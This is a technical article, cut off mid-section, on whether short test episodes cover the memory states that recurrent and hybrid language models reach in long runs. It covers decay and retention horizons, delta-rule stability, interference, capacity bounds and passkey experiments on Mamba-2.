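# Whether short evaluations cover the memory states that recurrent models reach in long runs

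## Recurrent memory and what a bounded test sees of it

A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Every new token changes that memory, and earlier text can influence the next prediction only through it. The content of the memory at a given moment is the model's state. Recurrent networks are older than the attention mechanism that most large language models rely on, and for some years they played little part in large models. They have returned because they need less computing power to run on long texts. Several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 use recurrent layers for about three quarters of their depth.

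Developers usually test a language model in episodes, which are runs of bounded length that start from an empty memory. In use, the model may read far more text than any episode contained, and its memory may then reach states that never occurred in testing. Sometimes this is harmless because the later states resemble the tested ones, but in other cases performance collapses. To tell these cases apart, we need to know something about how the memory works.

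### How a recurrent layer works

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, give a general form that fits most modern designs. At each token t the layer updates its state and then reads from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here x is the input, h the state and y the output. The matrix A determines how much of the old state is kept, B how the new token is added to the state, and C what the layer reads out from it. Standard implementations set the state to zero before the first token, which is equivalent to having no earlier text. A model stacks many such layers, and its full state consists of the states of all its layers.

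An attention layer, by contrast, stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. At each later token it compares a query with all the stored keys, turns the scores into weights and returns the weighted sum of the values, so its record grows with the text. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough by the developers of a program that runs language models, gives memory figures for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that contains both kinds of layer. The 24 attention layers add about 27 kilobytes per token on each processor, while the 69 recurrent layers take about 54 megabytes per request, however long the text becomes. The attention record is the larger of the two after about 2,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it is about 500 times as large. The recurrent state saves memory on long texts, but it has no separate place for any one word because the layer stores everything it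 has read in the same set of numbers.

### Four ways to write to the memory

Most recurrent layers in current large models store their state as a matrix $S$. Each token supplies a key $k$, which acts as an address, and a value $v$, the content to store there. The layer reads the memory by computing $S^\top q$ for a query $q$. Designs differ in how they use each new key and value to update $S$.

Plain accumulation adds each new entry to the old ones:

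$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The memory adds new values to what it already holds and never removes anything. If the model stores the value 1 under a key and later stores 4 under the same key, a read returns their sum, 5. In SGLang's example, a man is in Beijing at first and later moves to Shanghai, and the memory returns a blend of the two cities.

Accumulation with decay shrinks the old state before each write:

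$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The layer computes F from the input as a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. Mamba-2, a widely used design, works this way. Old memory entries now fade, at a rate that determines how long the memory can hold anything. Amirkhanyan and Cheng (2026) point out the weakness in *Systolic Linear Attention*: decay fades all stored keys together, including those still needed.

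The delta rule corrects one entry at a time. The layer reads the value that the memory currently returns for the key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

For a key of length one, β = 1 replaces the old value completely, so after storing 1 and then 4 under the same key, a read returns 4. With β = 0.5, it returns 2.5. A write leaves entries under other keys unchanged only if those keys are at right angles to the current one. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, combines the delta rule with a single decay rate for each head (one of the parallel units in a layer). Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each row of the matrix its own rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that KDA reduces to the Gated DeltaNet form if all the rates are equal.

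In test-time training the state is itself a set of weights W, belonging to a small model inside the layer. To read a token is to train that small model by one step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_W\, \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

The loss ℓ measures the small model's error on the current token, and η sets the step size. These fast weights change while the model is in use, whereas the slow weights, everything else in the network, stay fixed after training. The delta rule is the simplest case. If the small model is the matrix S itself and the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert v_t - S^\top k_t\rVert^2$, the gradient with respect to S is $-k_t(v_t - S^\top k_t)^\top$, and a gradient step of size β is exactly the delta rule. A model with a memory is therefore not sharply distinct from a model that keeps learning in use. The practical difference is that fast weights can form a network of several layers, which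 makes the readout more than a simple product, and can start from nonzero values.

### Measuring performance along a run

Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token: a perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. Benchmarks often average it over a whole text, which can bury a late deterioration under thousands of good early predictions. Position-wise perplexity averages over many texts at one position instead. With q for the model's probabilities and x for a text drawn from the test distribution,

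$$\text{PPL}(t) = \exp \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log q(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use this quantity to define length generalization. They find the position within the training length (the number of tokens in the training sequences) where the model's perplexity is lowest. The model generalizes to a longer length if perplexity stays at or below that minimum at every later position up to that length. This standard is strict but reasonable, since more context should not make prediction harder.

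A model can have low perplexity on long text even if it forgets distant words, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on one particular word a hundred thousand tokens earlier. Passkey retrieval tests for this forgetting directly by requiring the model to repeat a short number hidden somewhere in a long text.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives an example in which prediction loss improved with length while task scores got worse. NVIDIA trained the base version of its Nemotron 3 Nano on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens and tested it on code repositories of more than a million. The average loss over all tokens up to each point kept falling to the end. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that includes retrieval, the same model scored 74.5 at 128,000 tokens, 66.0 at 512,000 and 54.2 at a million. Anyone who looked only at the loss would have concluded that the model was still improving at a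 million tokens. A small part of the discrepancy may arise because a running average changes slowly when predictions get worse late in a sequence. The decline on RULER also may not come from the recurrent layers, since the model has attention layers too and the tasks get harder with length.

### What an episode of length T samples

Suppose texts come from a fixed distribution, and let $D_t$ be the distribution of states after $t$ tokens. An episode of length $T$ samples $D_0$ to $D_{T-1}$. A longer run also samples $D_t$ for $t \geq T$, and the states it samples there are its late states. For training, $T$ is the training length, and for testing, it is the test length, which is often different.

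Buitrago Ruiz and Gu write a recurrent model's output as a function of the current token and the state. The tokens at position 100,000 of a book look much like those at position 1,000, so if performance has changed between the two, the state is the likely cause. This reasoning is the starting point for their unexplored states hypothesis, which is that models fail on long sequences because they reach states that never arose in training.

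To judge coverage, we need to know how much of the late distribution lies in states the tests rarely or never reach, and whether the model still works in those states. Length alone isn't enough to determine either. If old entries fade fast, $D_t$ may stop changing after a few thousand tokens, and a test somewhat longer than that samples the same states as a run of a million tokens. But if $D_t$ keeps changing, no fixed T is enough.

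Tests can cover a region of memory states, but not the exact states that a long run will reach. In Kimi K3, each head holds a 128 by 128 matrix, and there are 96 heads in each of 69 layers, which makes about 109 million numbers in all. Practically no two texts will produce the same values. It is hard to say which differences between states matter, but a late state can differ from the tested ones in at least three ways.

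The values in a recurrent model's memory may grow larger in a long run. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured this in the 130-million-parameter version of Mamba-2, which was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. By position 8,192, the spread of the state's values had nearly doubled. Such growth is easy to detect, but they also found evidence that large values do not cause failure once training has included them. After brief further training from non-empty starting states, the model handled long texts well, even though the magnitude of its state was now higher at almost every position.

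Two states can have the same overall size and still give different answers. Suppose two keys a and b have length one and are at right angles, and the stored values are single numbers. A memory that holds 1 under each key has size √2, and so does one that holds √2 under a and nothing under b. A query for b returns 1 from the first memory and 0 from the second, but a monitor that tracks only size would register no difference. Real states can differ in far more ways. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu traced the shift in Mamba-2 to particular layers and heads, and a single total over the whole memory can dilute such a localized shift.

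**Content.** A deployment may fill the memory with content that no test text includes, such as thousands of lines of tool output or a long stretch of the model's own earlier reasoning. A longer test made up of novels would not cover such content. Kimi (2026) warns in its announcement of K3 that output quality may become highly unstable if a user switches to K3 in the middle of a session with another model. Kimi explains that K3 learned from histories that preserve its own reasoning. The attention layers also read the other model's history, so the instability may have nothing to do with recurrent memory. But it does show that a model's output can depend on what its context contains as well as on how long the context is.

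### The models in use

Nearly all large models with recurrent layers are hybrids that also have attention layers. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counted 101 published model designs in early September 2026. Twenty-two had recurrent layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, had no attention. The layer counts below come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) for Kimi Linear, *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) for Qwen3-Next, the Alice AI Team's report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) for Yandex's model, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* for the rest.

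| Model | Type of recurrent layer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear 48B | KDA | 20 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | KDA | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Gated DeltaNet | 3 for every attention layer | |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Gated DeltaNet | 48 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba-2 | 48 | 12 |
| AliceAI-Foundation 80B | KDA | 36 | 12 |
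| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA | 34 | 11 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | KDA | 35 | 7 |
| Ling 3.0, 560B version | KDA | 63 | 9 |

Models that mix recurrent and attention layers usually have three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and the 560-billion-parameter Ling, from October 2026, has seven. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, keeps all 69 of K3's recurrent layers, but its other 24 layers no longer attend to the whole text at every step. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that each of these layers selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens per query, though any token can still be selected later.

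Some recent models do not follow this trend. GLM-5.4 and an update of Tencent's Hy4, two large releases of late November 2026, have no recurrent layers. GLM-5.4 runs some of its layers twice for each token, but this repetition in depth does not create a fixed-size memory. MiniMax went back to full attention with its M2 model in 2025. According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the team had found that linear attention seemed to work on regular prompts but had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn tasks. Those tasks are harder as well as longer, so the result only suggests that length matters, but the easier prompts did give the wrong impression of linear attention.

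The attention layers of a hybrid model keep an exact record of the text, which gives the model a second way to access earlier content. But in Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3, these layers have no position encoding of their own, and the model gets its information about order from the recurrent layers. An unfamiliar recurrent state late in a run could therefore also disrupt the model's use of the exact record.

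Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained small hybrids, mostly of up to a billion parameters, on texts of 4,000 tokens. One layer in four used full attention. The rest were recurrent in some models and used attention over a window of only 128 tokens in others. The recurrent hybrids did better than the windowed ones within 4,000 tokens and worse beyond. Since all the models used the same type of full-attention layer, the difference most likely comes from the other layers, because a recurrent state carries old text along while a window drops it. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the recurrent hybrids came out ahead. This suggests that hybrids, at least small ones, do have the weakness, but that training on longer text can remove it.

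Large models are trained on sequences of different lengths at different stages. Yandex trained AliceAI-Foundation on 17.5 trillion tokens in sequences of about 8,000. Later stages used sequences of up to 262,144 tokens but together made up only about 3% of the total. The published long-context scores stop at 128,000 tokens, and Yandex notes that they do not establish performance at 256,000. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used sequences of 512,000 tokens in continued pretraining and 256,000 in supervised fine-tuning, while the long-context tasks in reinforcement learning had inputs of at most 32,000. Behaviour that a model learned in the last stage may therefore have been trained over a much narrower range of memory states than its general command of language was.

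### How often the memory starts afresh

In ordinary use, the context window limits the age of a state, to 1,048,576 tokens for Kimi K3. A new conversation begins with an empty memory or with a saved state that already holds some shared opening text. The memory is not normally reset within a conversation. The application sends the full message history back at every turn, as Kimi requires for K3, and the server could reread all of it from the start. To save that work, the serving program SGLang stores read-only copies of the recurrent state and loads one into a private slot when a request begins with text it has already processed. vLLM (2026) has its own version. Apart from rounding, the restored state matches what a full rereading would produce, so the tenth turn of a conversation starts from a memory of the previous nine. Kimi puts the rate of such reuse above 90% in coding work.

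Mid-task resets come mainly from compaction, in which the software around the model replaces a long history with a shorter version. The model then rebuilds its state from the shorter text. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, K3 scored 91.2 when Kimi triggered compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 with the full window and no compaction. Carrying its state through a very long history seems to have lowered K3's score only slightly, though the two settings can differ only on attempts longer than 300,000 tokens.

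Compaction also makes a task's duration a poor guide to the age of the state. Kimi describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a chip on its own. Two days of work may be one very long text or a chain of shorter ones. The number of tokens since the last reset is more useful for judging the state's magnitude and arrangement. It is not enough for judging content, because the model restarts from a compacted history, a kind of text that standard test episodes seldom contain.

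## What theory says about the states of a long run

The simplest recurrent memory is a single number that shrinks by a constant factor at every token and then has a new input added to it. A few lines of algebra describe how it changes over a run of any length and show how a test can stop too early.

### How long a decaying memory takes to settle

Suppose the memory starts at zero, keeps a fraction a of its content at each token and adds 1:

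$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + 1, \qquad h_t = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1} = \frac{1-a^t}{1-a}$$

If a is below 1, $a^t$ shrinks towards zero and the memory approaches a final level of 1/(1−a). After t tokens it has reached the fraction $1-a^t$ of that level. With a = 0.999, the final level is 1,000, and a test of 2,048 tokens ends at 871, or 87% of it. With a = 0.9999, the final level is 10,000, and the same test ends at 1,852, or 18.5% of it. The two values of a differ by less than 0.001, but in a long run the memory with a = 0.9999 will reach values more than five times as large as any in the test.

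The retention horizon is a more convenient way to express the rate:

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln a}$$

An entry's strength after t tokens is $a^t = e^{-t/\tau}$, where τ is the horizon, so about 37% of it is left after τ tokens. The memory reaches 63% of its final level after one horizon, 95% after three and 99% after five.

| Decay factor a | Retention horizon (tokens) | Share of final level after 2,048 tokens | Tokens needed for 95% |
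|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% | 300 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 87% | 3,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 18.5% | 30,000 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 2% | 300,000 |

Test episodes must therefore be several times longer than the longest horizon in the model. The average horizon is a poor guide to the length needed, because a few slow channels are enough to keep the state changing. Amirkhanyan and Cheng found some channels in Kimi Linear with horizons of more than a million tokens.

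Real inputs vary in sign and size. If they are independent with mean zero, the memory's mean stays at zero and only its variance grows. After t tokens, the variance has reached a fraction $1-a^{2t}$ of its final value. For a = 0.9999, that is 34% after 2,048 tokens. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a state with many channels, assuming random input weights and fixed decay factors spread evenly between two values below 1. The expected squared size of the state then converges to a finite limit, which grows without bound as the slowest decay factor approaches 1.

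In Lu and colleagues' measurements of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on book texts, the largest state norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) stayed between 159 and 166 from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. It was 876 at 8,000 tokens and about 1,200 from 16,000 to 64,000. The growth had stopped by 16,000 tokens, although Lu and colleagues describe it as divergence. The early plateau is more worrying for test design, because the state looked settled for thousands of tokens and then grew sevenfold. A memory with constant decay grows fastest at the start, but Mamba-2 computes its decay from the input, so it need not follow that pattern. A flat curve within a test is therefore weak evidence that the state has finished changing.

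### Which memories settle

Decay makes the distribution of states settle because the effect of older contents fades. Suppose two copies of a memory start with different contents and process the same text. Both add the same entries, so the new entries don't affect the difference between them, which shrinks by the factor a at every token. After several horizons the copies are practically equal, and the state depends only on recent text. If the text around position 1,000,000 has the same distribution as the text around position 10,000, the states at those positions also have the same distribution, and a long enough test covers them.

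The argument still holds if the decay varies from token to token, as long as the product of the decay factors goes to zero. Upper layers take their input from the lower ones and can settle only after them, so the whole model may need longer than its slowest layer alone. The argument fails when the model reads its own output, as an agent that writes most of its own context does. Two copies with slightly different states may then output different tokens, after which they no longer receive the same input.

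Bounding the size of the state takes weaker assumptions than showing that its distribution settles. *LongSSM* (Wang, 2024) shows that if the slowest decay factor is λ, the state after T tokens can exceed its starting size by at most $(1-\lambda^T)/(1-\lambda)$ times the largest input. This holds for any bounded input, steady or not. But a bounded state can still keep moving into parts of its range that no test has covered.

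**No decay.** With plain accumulation, a = 1 and the difference between the two copies never shrinks. *MIRA* (2026) describes this in control theory terms as a memory whose poles, the factors that multiply parts of the state at each token, all equal 1. Under a constant input, the state grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Under independent inputs with mean zero, its spread grows with the square root of that number, more slowly but still without limit. In an experiment in *Variational Linear Attention* (2026), the state norm of plain linear attention reached about 1,600 after 1,000 tokens, while an error-correcting update kept it below 15.

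Rescaling helps only partly. Some designs divide the output by a running total of the keys, which can keep the output in range while the underlying state keeps growing. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a stricter fix, in which the layer scales the state to a constant size before each read, so the remaining changes are mainly in direction.

**Decay or a contracting delta rule.** The erase step of the delta rule multiplies the state by $I - \beta k k^\top$. For a key of length one and β between 0 and 1, this scales the part of the state along the key by 1−β and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so it never enlarges the state. The difference between two copies of the state shrinks toward zero if the keys in steady text keep covering all directions, or if the layer adds decay, as Gated DeltaNet and KDA do.

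Without decay, the delta rule does not guarantee that the state stays bounded for arbitrary input. Suppose the values are single numbers, so that the state is a vector, and each new key is at right angles to the state. The layer then has nothing to erase, so each write of size 1 adds 1 to the squared norm, and after t writes the norm is √t. *Variational Linear Attention* argues that growth stops once the memory has learned its associations, because the error it corrects falls to zero. That is plausible for text that repeats the same associations, but text that keeps introducing new ones will keep producing errors.

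**Learned or nonlinear updates.** Small changes to the update rule can remove the guarantee. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 successor to Gated DeltaNet, reads the content to erase with a reweighted version of the key but subtracts it along the original key. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the erase step enlarges some states whenever these two directions differ. For example, if the key is (1, 1)/√2 and the erase gate passes only the first coordinate, the erase step turns a state of (−1, 1) into (−0.5, 1.5), raising its norm from 1.41 to 1.58. The paper also constructs a sequence of tokens in which these gains compound, so that a single write grows exponentially without any further writes.

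The growth also occurred in practice. Zhang and colleagues pretrained Gated DeltaNet-2 on sequences of 64,000 tokens, and 3 of 8 runs failed. When they replayed the text that had triggered one failure, the state overflowed at token 52,736, so an episode of 50,000 tokens would have ended before the overflow. The loss would also have been a poor warning, because one run finished training normally even though an entry in its state had reached about 3 × 10³⁶. When they repeated the replay with all writes blocked after the first 64 tokens, the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 continued to grow, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed. The stabilised version makes the two directions agree, which limits growth to the order of √T over T tokens. This rules out the explosion but does not show that the distribution of states settles.

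If the memory is a small network with several layers, each update depends nonlinearly on the current weights. No general theorem guarantees that these weights settle, and only experiments can show whether they drift.

**When the input shifts.** The level at which a memory settles depends on the kind of text. Suppose a memory with a = 0.999 has settled at 1,000 under an input of 1 per token, and the input then rises to 3. The new final level is 3,000, and the memory passes 2,260 within the next 1,000 tokens. In a test on only the first kind of text, the memory would never exceed 1,000, however long the test ran. In models that compute their decay from the input, the new text can also change the horizon, so testers would need separate estimates of the settling time for source code, conversation and tool output. Because of decay, the old text loses its influence after several horizons, and a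 test on the new text alone can then reach the same states. If a deployment alternates between kinds of text faster than the memory settles, the tests have to alternate too.

### Does more context always help an ideal predictor?

Wang defines weak and strong length extension without referring to the training length, unlike Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's standard for length generalization. A model has weak length extension if, beyond some length $T_0$, its perplexity never rises as the text gets longer. If no such $T_0$ exists, the model has no length extension. Strong length extension requires perplexity to fall with every additional token.

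Wang proves that weak length extension exists for an ideal predictor of text whose statistics do not depend on position. Write $H(X_i \mid \dots)$ for the uncertainty about token i given earlier tokens. Then

$$H(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}) \;\le\; H(X_i \mid X_2,\dots,X_{i-1}) \;=\; H(X_{i-1} \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-2})$$

The inequality holds because dropping a token from the context cannot lower the ideal predictor's uncertainty. The equality holds because shifting the text by one position does not change this uncertainty. Uncertainty at position i is therefore no higher than at position i−1.

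This makes weak length extension a reasonable standard, because a rise in perplexity on steady text must come from the model. The theorem does not imply that any trained model meets the standard. Wang cites a result that recurrent models can approximate the ideal predictor, but this does not show that training on short sequences finds suitable weights. Wang also concludes that the uncertainty falls to zero, which is true only if the total uncertainty of an endless text is finite. For a series of fair coin tosses, the uncertainty stays at one bit per toss. Ordinary text also keeps introducing new information, so its perplexity should level off above the minimum of 1.

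*LongSSM* gives a second argument that short training does not determine a model's late behaviour. In a linear recurrent layer, the influence of an input s tokens ago follows a curve. Training on sequences of length T fits this curve only up to s = T, and the model has to extrapolate the rest. Wang shows that a change of variables turns this into extrapolating a polynomial, which is notoriously unreliable. For example, after 2,048 tokens the single-number memory reaches 1,852 with a = 0.9999 and 2,048 with a = 1, a difference that training might easily leave uncorrected. After 100,000 tokens, the values are 10,000 and 100,000. Adding parameters does not remove this error, because the training data contain nothing that would correct it.

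### How entries interfere

A memory that has settled may still be too full to read. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, write the state of Mamba-2 as a weighted sum of everything the layer has read. For a memory with decay, where $\alpha_i$ is the product of all decay factors since token i, the state and the result of reading it with a key $k_s$ of length one are

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i\, k_i v_i^\top, \qquad S_t^\top k_s = \alpha_s v_s + \sum_{i \ne s} \alpha_i\,(k_i^\top k_s)\, v_i$$

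The first term of the readout is the entry we wanted, scaled down according to its age. The second term comes from the overlap with every other entry in the memory, and it is guaranteed to be zero only if all the other keys are orthogonal to $k_s$.

In N dimensions, at most N nonzero keys can all be at right angles to one another. For example, in two dimensions, let the memory store 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1). Both reads are exact. A third key at right angles to both would have to be (0, 0), which cannot store anything. So let the third key be (0.6, 0.8), with the value 10. A read of the first key now returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11, and a read of the second returns 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. More generally, if N keys are at right angles to one another, we can use their directions as coordinate axes, and any further key must have a nonzero coordinate along at least one of them.

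If keys are random unit vectors in N dimensions, the mean squared overlap between two of them is 1/N. If m other entries are equally strong and have unrelated values, the mean squared interference when reading an entry is m/N times that entry's squared size. In a head with 128 key dimensions, 128 other entries therefore produce noise as large as the signal. This agrees with *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026), where an older theory of associative memory implies that retrieval in linear attention degrades quickly once the sequence length exceeds the order of the key dimension.

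Decay limits the noise. For a horizon of τ tokens, the squared weights of all past entries add up to about τ/2, so the mean squared interference settles near τ/(2N). With N = 128 and a horizon of 1,000 tokens, the noise settles at about twice the size of a fresh entry. With a horizon of 10,000, it settles at about six times, but has reached only 3.6 times after 2,048 tokens. The channels with the longest memory therefore have the most interference and take the longest to show it. Interference should be lower in trained models, because their keys are learned and the delta rule removes some of the overlap. A model must still learn to forget enough, and Chen and colleagues found that the training length this requires increases with the size of the state.

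### How much a fixed memory can hold

Clever keys cannot get around the number of bits in the state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider a model that reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D and must then repeat it. Once reading ends, the output depends only on the state. A memory with |S| possible states can therefore produce at most |S| different outputs, while there are $D^L$ possible strings. The probability of an error is at least

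$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

If the memory has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits, the model fails more than half the time. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the 109 million numbers in Kimi K3's recurrent state, even at 16 bits each, could hold more than 100 million such tokens. That is about a hundred times Kimi K3's context window, so this bound alone is no reason to expect failure in ordinary use.

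Models can fail well before they reach the bound. Jelassi and colleagues trained a Mamba model of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 tokens from an alphabet of about 30 symbols. It learned to copy these perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero just past that length. The copying method it had learned did not extend to longer strings. Lack of space cannot explain the failure, because a string of 50 such symbols contains only about 250 bits.

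Looking something up does not require the model to repeat the whole text, but the state must hold enough information to answer any question that might follow. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, prove this by splitting the work between two people. The first runs the model on the text and hands over the state. The second continues the run knowing only that state and the question, so if the model can answer every possible question, the state must contain all the information those answers require. For tasks such as finding the token that followed a given token in a text of length n, the state needs a number of bits proportional to n. A memory that grows more slowly than n must therefore fail once n is large enough. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not help, because the model generates it from the same state. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput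 tradeoff* (2024) contains an earlier bound of the same order for associative recall.

The memory a model needs depends mainly on how many different facts it must remember, which need not rise with the length of the text. If a long text keeps updating the same hundred facts, a memory with room for a hundred facts is enough. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) gives a similar construction, a three-layer hybrid that solves a recall task on uniformly random text with 99% probability. The sizes of its recurrent state and attention window depend mainly on the vocabulary. A test should therefore match a deployment in the number of facts the model must remember, as well as in tokens, because recalling one passkey from a million tokens of filler requires very little memory capacity.

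Later experiments show how much of the theoretical capacity models use. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), small models with gated linear attention needed a larger state to reach 90% accuracy as the number of key-value pairs rose. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), models trained specifically for recall could retrieve about S/32 pairs from a state of S numbers with a vocabulary of 8,192, and about S/36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. If any token can be a value, both ratios come to about 0.4 bits per number, compared with the 16 or 32 bits normally used to store one. At S/36, a recurrent layer the size of Kimi K3's would hold about 44,000 pairs. This is a much tighter limit than the one from counting bits, but only a rough guide, because K3 uses a different update rule and has 69 such layers.

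Hybrids with full attention escape these bounds because their attention record grows with the text. Wen and colleagues prove that one attention layer on top of a recurrent network is enough for all the retrieval tasks in their theorem. Attention over a fixed window does not escape the bounds. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) counts the bits in each design, and a window adds only a constant number. The recurrent state still matters in a hybrid with full attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) analyses a task in which the model must follow a series of swaps to find which position to look up, then fetch the value stored there. A hybrid can solve it by tracking the swaps in a recurrent layer and fetching the value with attention.

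A recurrent model can recall poorly even when its memory is not full. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained very small recurrent models that could recall 32 pairs but did no better than chance when they had to find one of only 4 pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. They failed even at the shortest length tested, which was within the training range. When Boesch and Wee changed only the training, increasing the distance between the pairs and the question step by step, accuracy rose from 2% to 100% in the best case, and 7 of 10 training runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 10 before.

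## Experiments on overfull memory

If decay works as intended, a recurrent model that has read a long text should lose a fact from far back but still return one from a few hundred tokens ago. Chen and colleagues tested this on the public Mamba-2 models with passkey retrieval. They hid a five-digit number in a text that repeated the same few filler sentences, varying the number's position in even steps and the text's length from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. Every model except the smallest (130 million parameters) retrieved the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero at every model size, even when the number was near the end.

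When a model loses a recent number, earlier text must be disturbing the read, because fading cannot explain the loss. A passkey 500 tokens before the question has faded about as much in a text of 32,000 tokens as in one of 8,000, but the longer text has more tokens before the passkey. The interference formula predicts this effect for a memory that keeps too much.

It is less clear how far the models had gone beyond their training length, which Chen and colleagues give as 8,000 tokens and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give as 2,048. The shorter figure agrees better with measurements by Lu and colleagues, in which the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on books rose from 9.5 at 2,000 tokens to 10.5 at 4,000 and 25.5 at 8,000. If the shorter figure is right, passkey retrieval still worked at lengths where ordinary prediction had already deteriorated. NVIDIA saw the reverse in Nemotron 3 Nano, so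 neither measure can replace the other.

### Evidence that Mamba-2 keeps too much

Chen and colleagues first measured how much of the first token's entry remained during the run. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads they plotted still retained more than 99.7% of the entry's original strength after 8,000 tokens, which corresponds to a retention horizon of about 2.7 million tokens. These heads have a decay mechanism, but over any text the model is likely to process, they accumulate entries almost as if they had no decay.

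They then fed the model only line breaks and tracked the values in its state. The mean and variance of some heads changed sharply once the input passed the training length. At 20,000 tokens, a few channels accounted for most of the increased variance in one such head, and the rest were fairly stable. Ordinary text, passkey prompts and random tokens gave similar results. In two other recurrent models, HGRN-2 and RWKV-6, perplexity on the line breaks rose well before the training length, so unusual text can cause problems even at lengths that training covered.

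The third piece of evidence comes from making the model forget more without retraining it. Mamba-2 computes a step size Δ from each token and uses it twice:

$$\alpha_t = e^{-\Delta_t \rho}, \qquad h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

Here α is the share of the old state that the head keeps, and ρ is a base decay rate that stays fixed after training. With a larger Δ, the head erases more of the old state and writes the new token more strongly.

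One of Chen and colleagues' methods multiplies α by 0.9999 and the strength of each write by 0.75. The first factor caps every retention horizon at 10,000 tokens, so a first token that would have kept 99.7% of its strength after 8,000 tokens keeps about 45%. Their other method removes everything older than the last r tokens by subtraction:

$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - \alpha_{t-r+1:t}\; h_{t-r}$$

The factor $\alpha_{t-r+1:t}$ is the product of the decay factors over those r tokens. If an old entry had strength 0.9 in the state r tokens ago, and the layer has since kept 80% of its content, the entry now has strength 0.72, which is exactly what the subtraction removes. The subtraction requires only a second copy of the state that runs r tokens behind the first. Rounding errors would build up in a long product of decay factors, so Chen and colleagues sum the step sizes and compute the product from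 that sum.

Both methods reduced the rise in prediction loss on long text, as did an older technique that halves Δ. The explanation does not easily account for the older technique's benefit, because halving Δ moves α closer to 1 and makes the model forget less. Halving Δ also halves every write, so weaker writing may account for part of the first method's benefit too. The first method and halving Δ both made predictions on short text worse. The subtraction removes only old text and leaves new writes at full strength, so it provides the best evidence that old content causes the rise in loss. However, lower loss did not guarantee recall. When Chen and colleagues tried various multipliers of Δ on the passkey task, accuracy stayed near zero at all lengths and positions.

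### A state too large for the training length

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to training on texts that are too short for the size of the state. If the state can hold a whole training sequence without much interference, forgetting does not lower the training loss, so training does not teach the model to forget. A larger state makes this more likely.

This implies that a model should forget less as training proceeds. To check, the researchers trained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens and tested it at intervals. Passkey accuracy rose within 512 tokens but slowly fell on longer texts. Early in training, the model forgot old text and could still find recent numbers in long contexts, but it lost that ability with further training. A developer who tested only within 512 tokens would have seen steady improvement and missed this loss.

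The explanation also implies that training on long enough sequences should make the model learn to forget. Chen and colleagues trained models of six sizes at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens and then ran each on texts of a million tokens, averaging the loss over 128 texts. A model passed if its loss never exceeded twice the highest value within the training length. That is a lenient standard, since it allows a large loss of quality, but it does detect collapse. The shortest training length that passed grew linearly with the size of the state:

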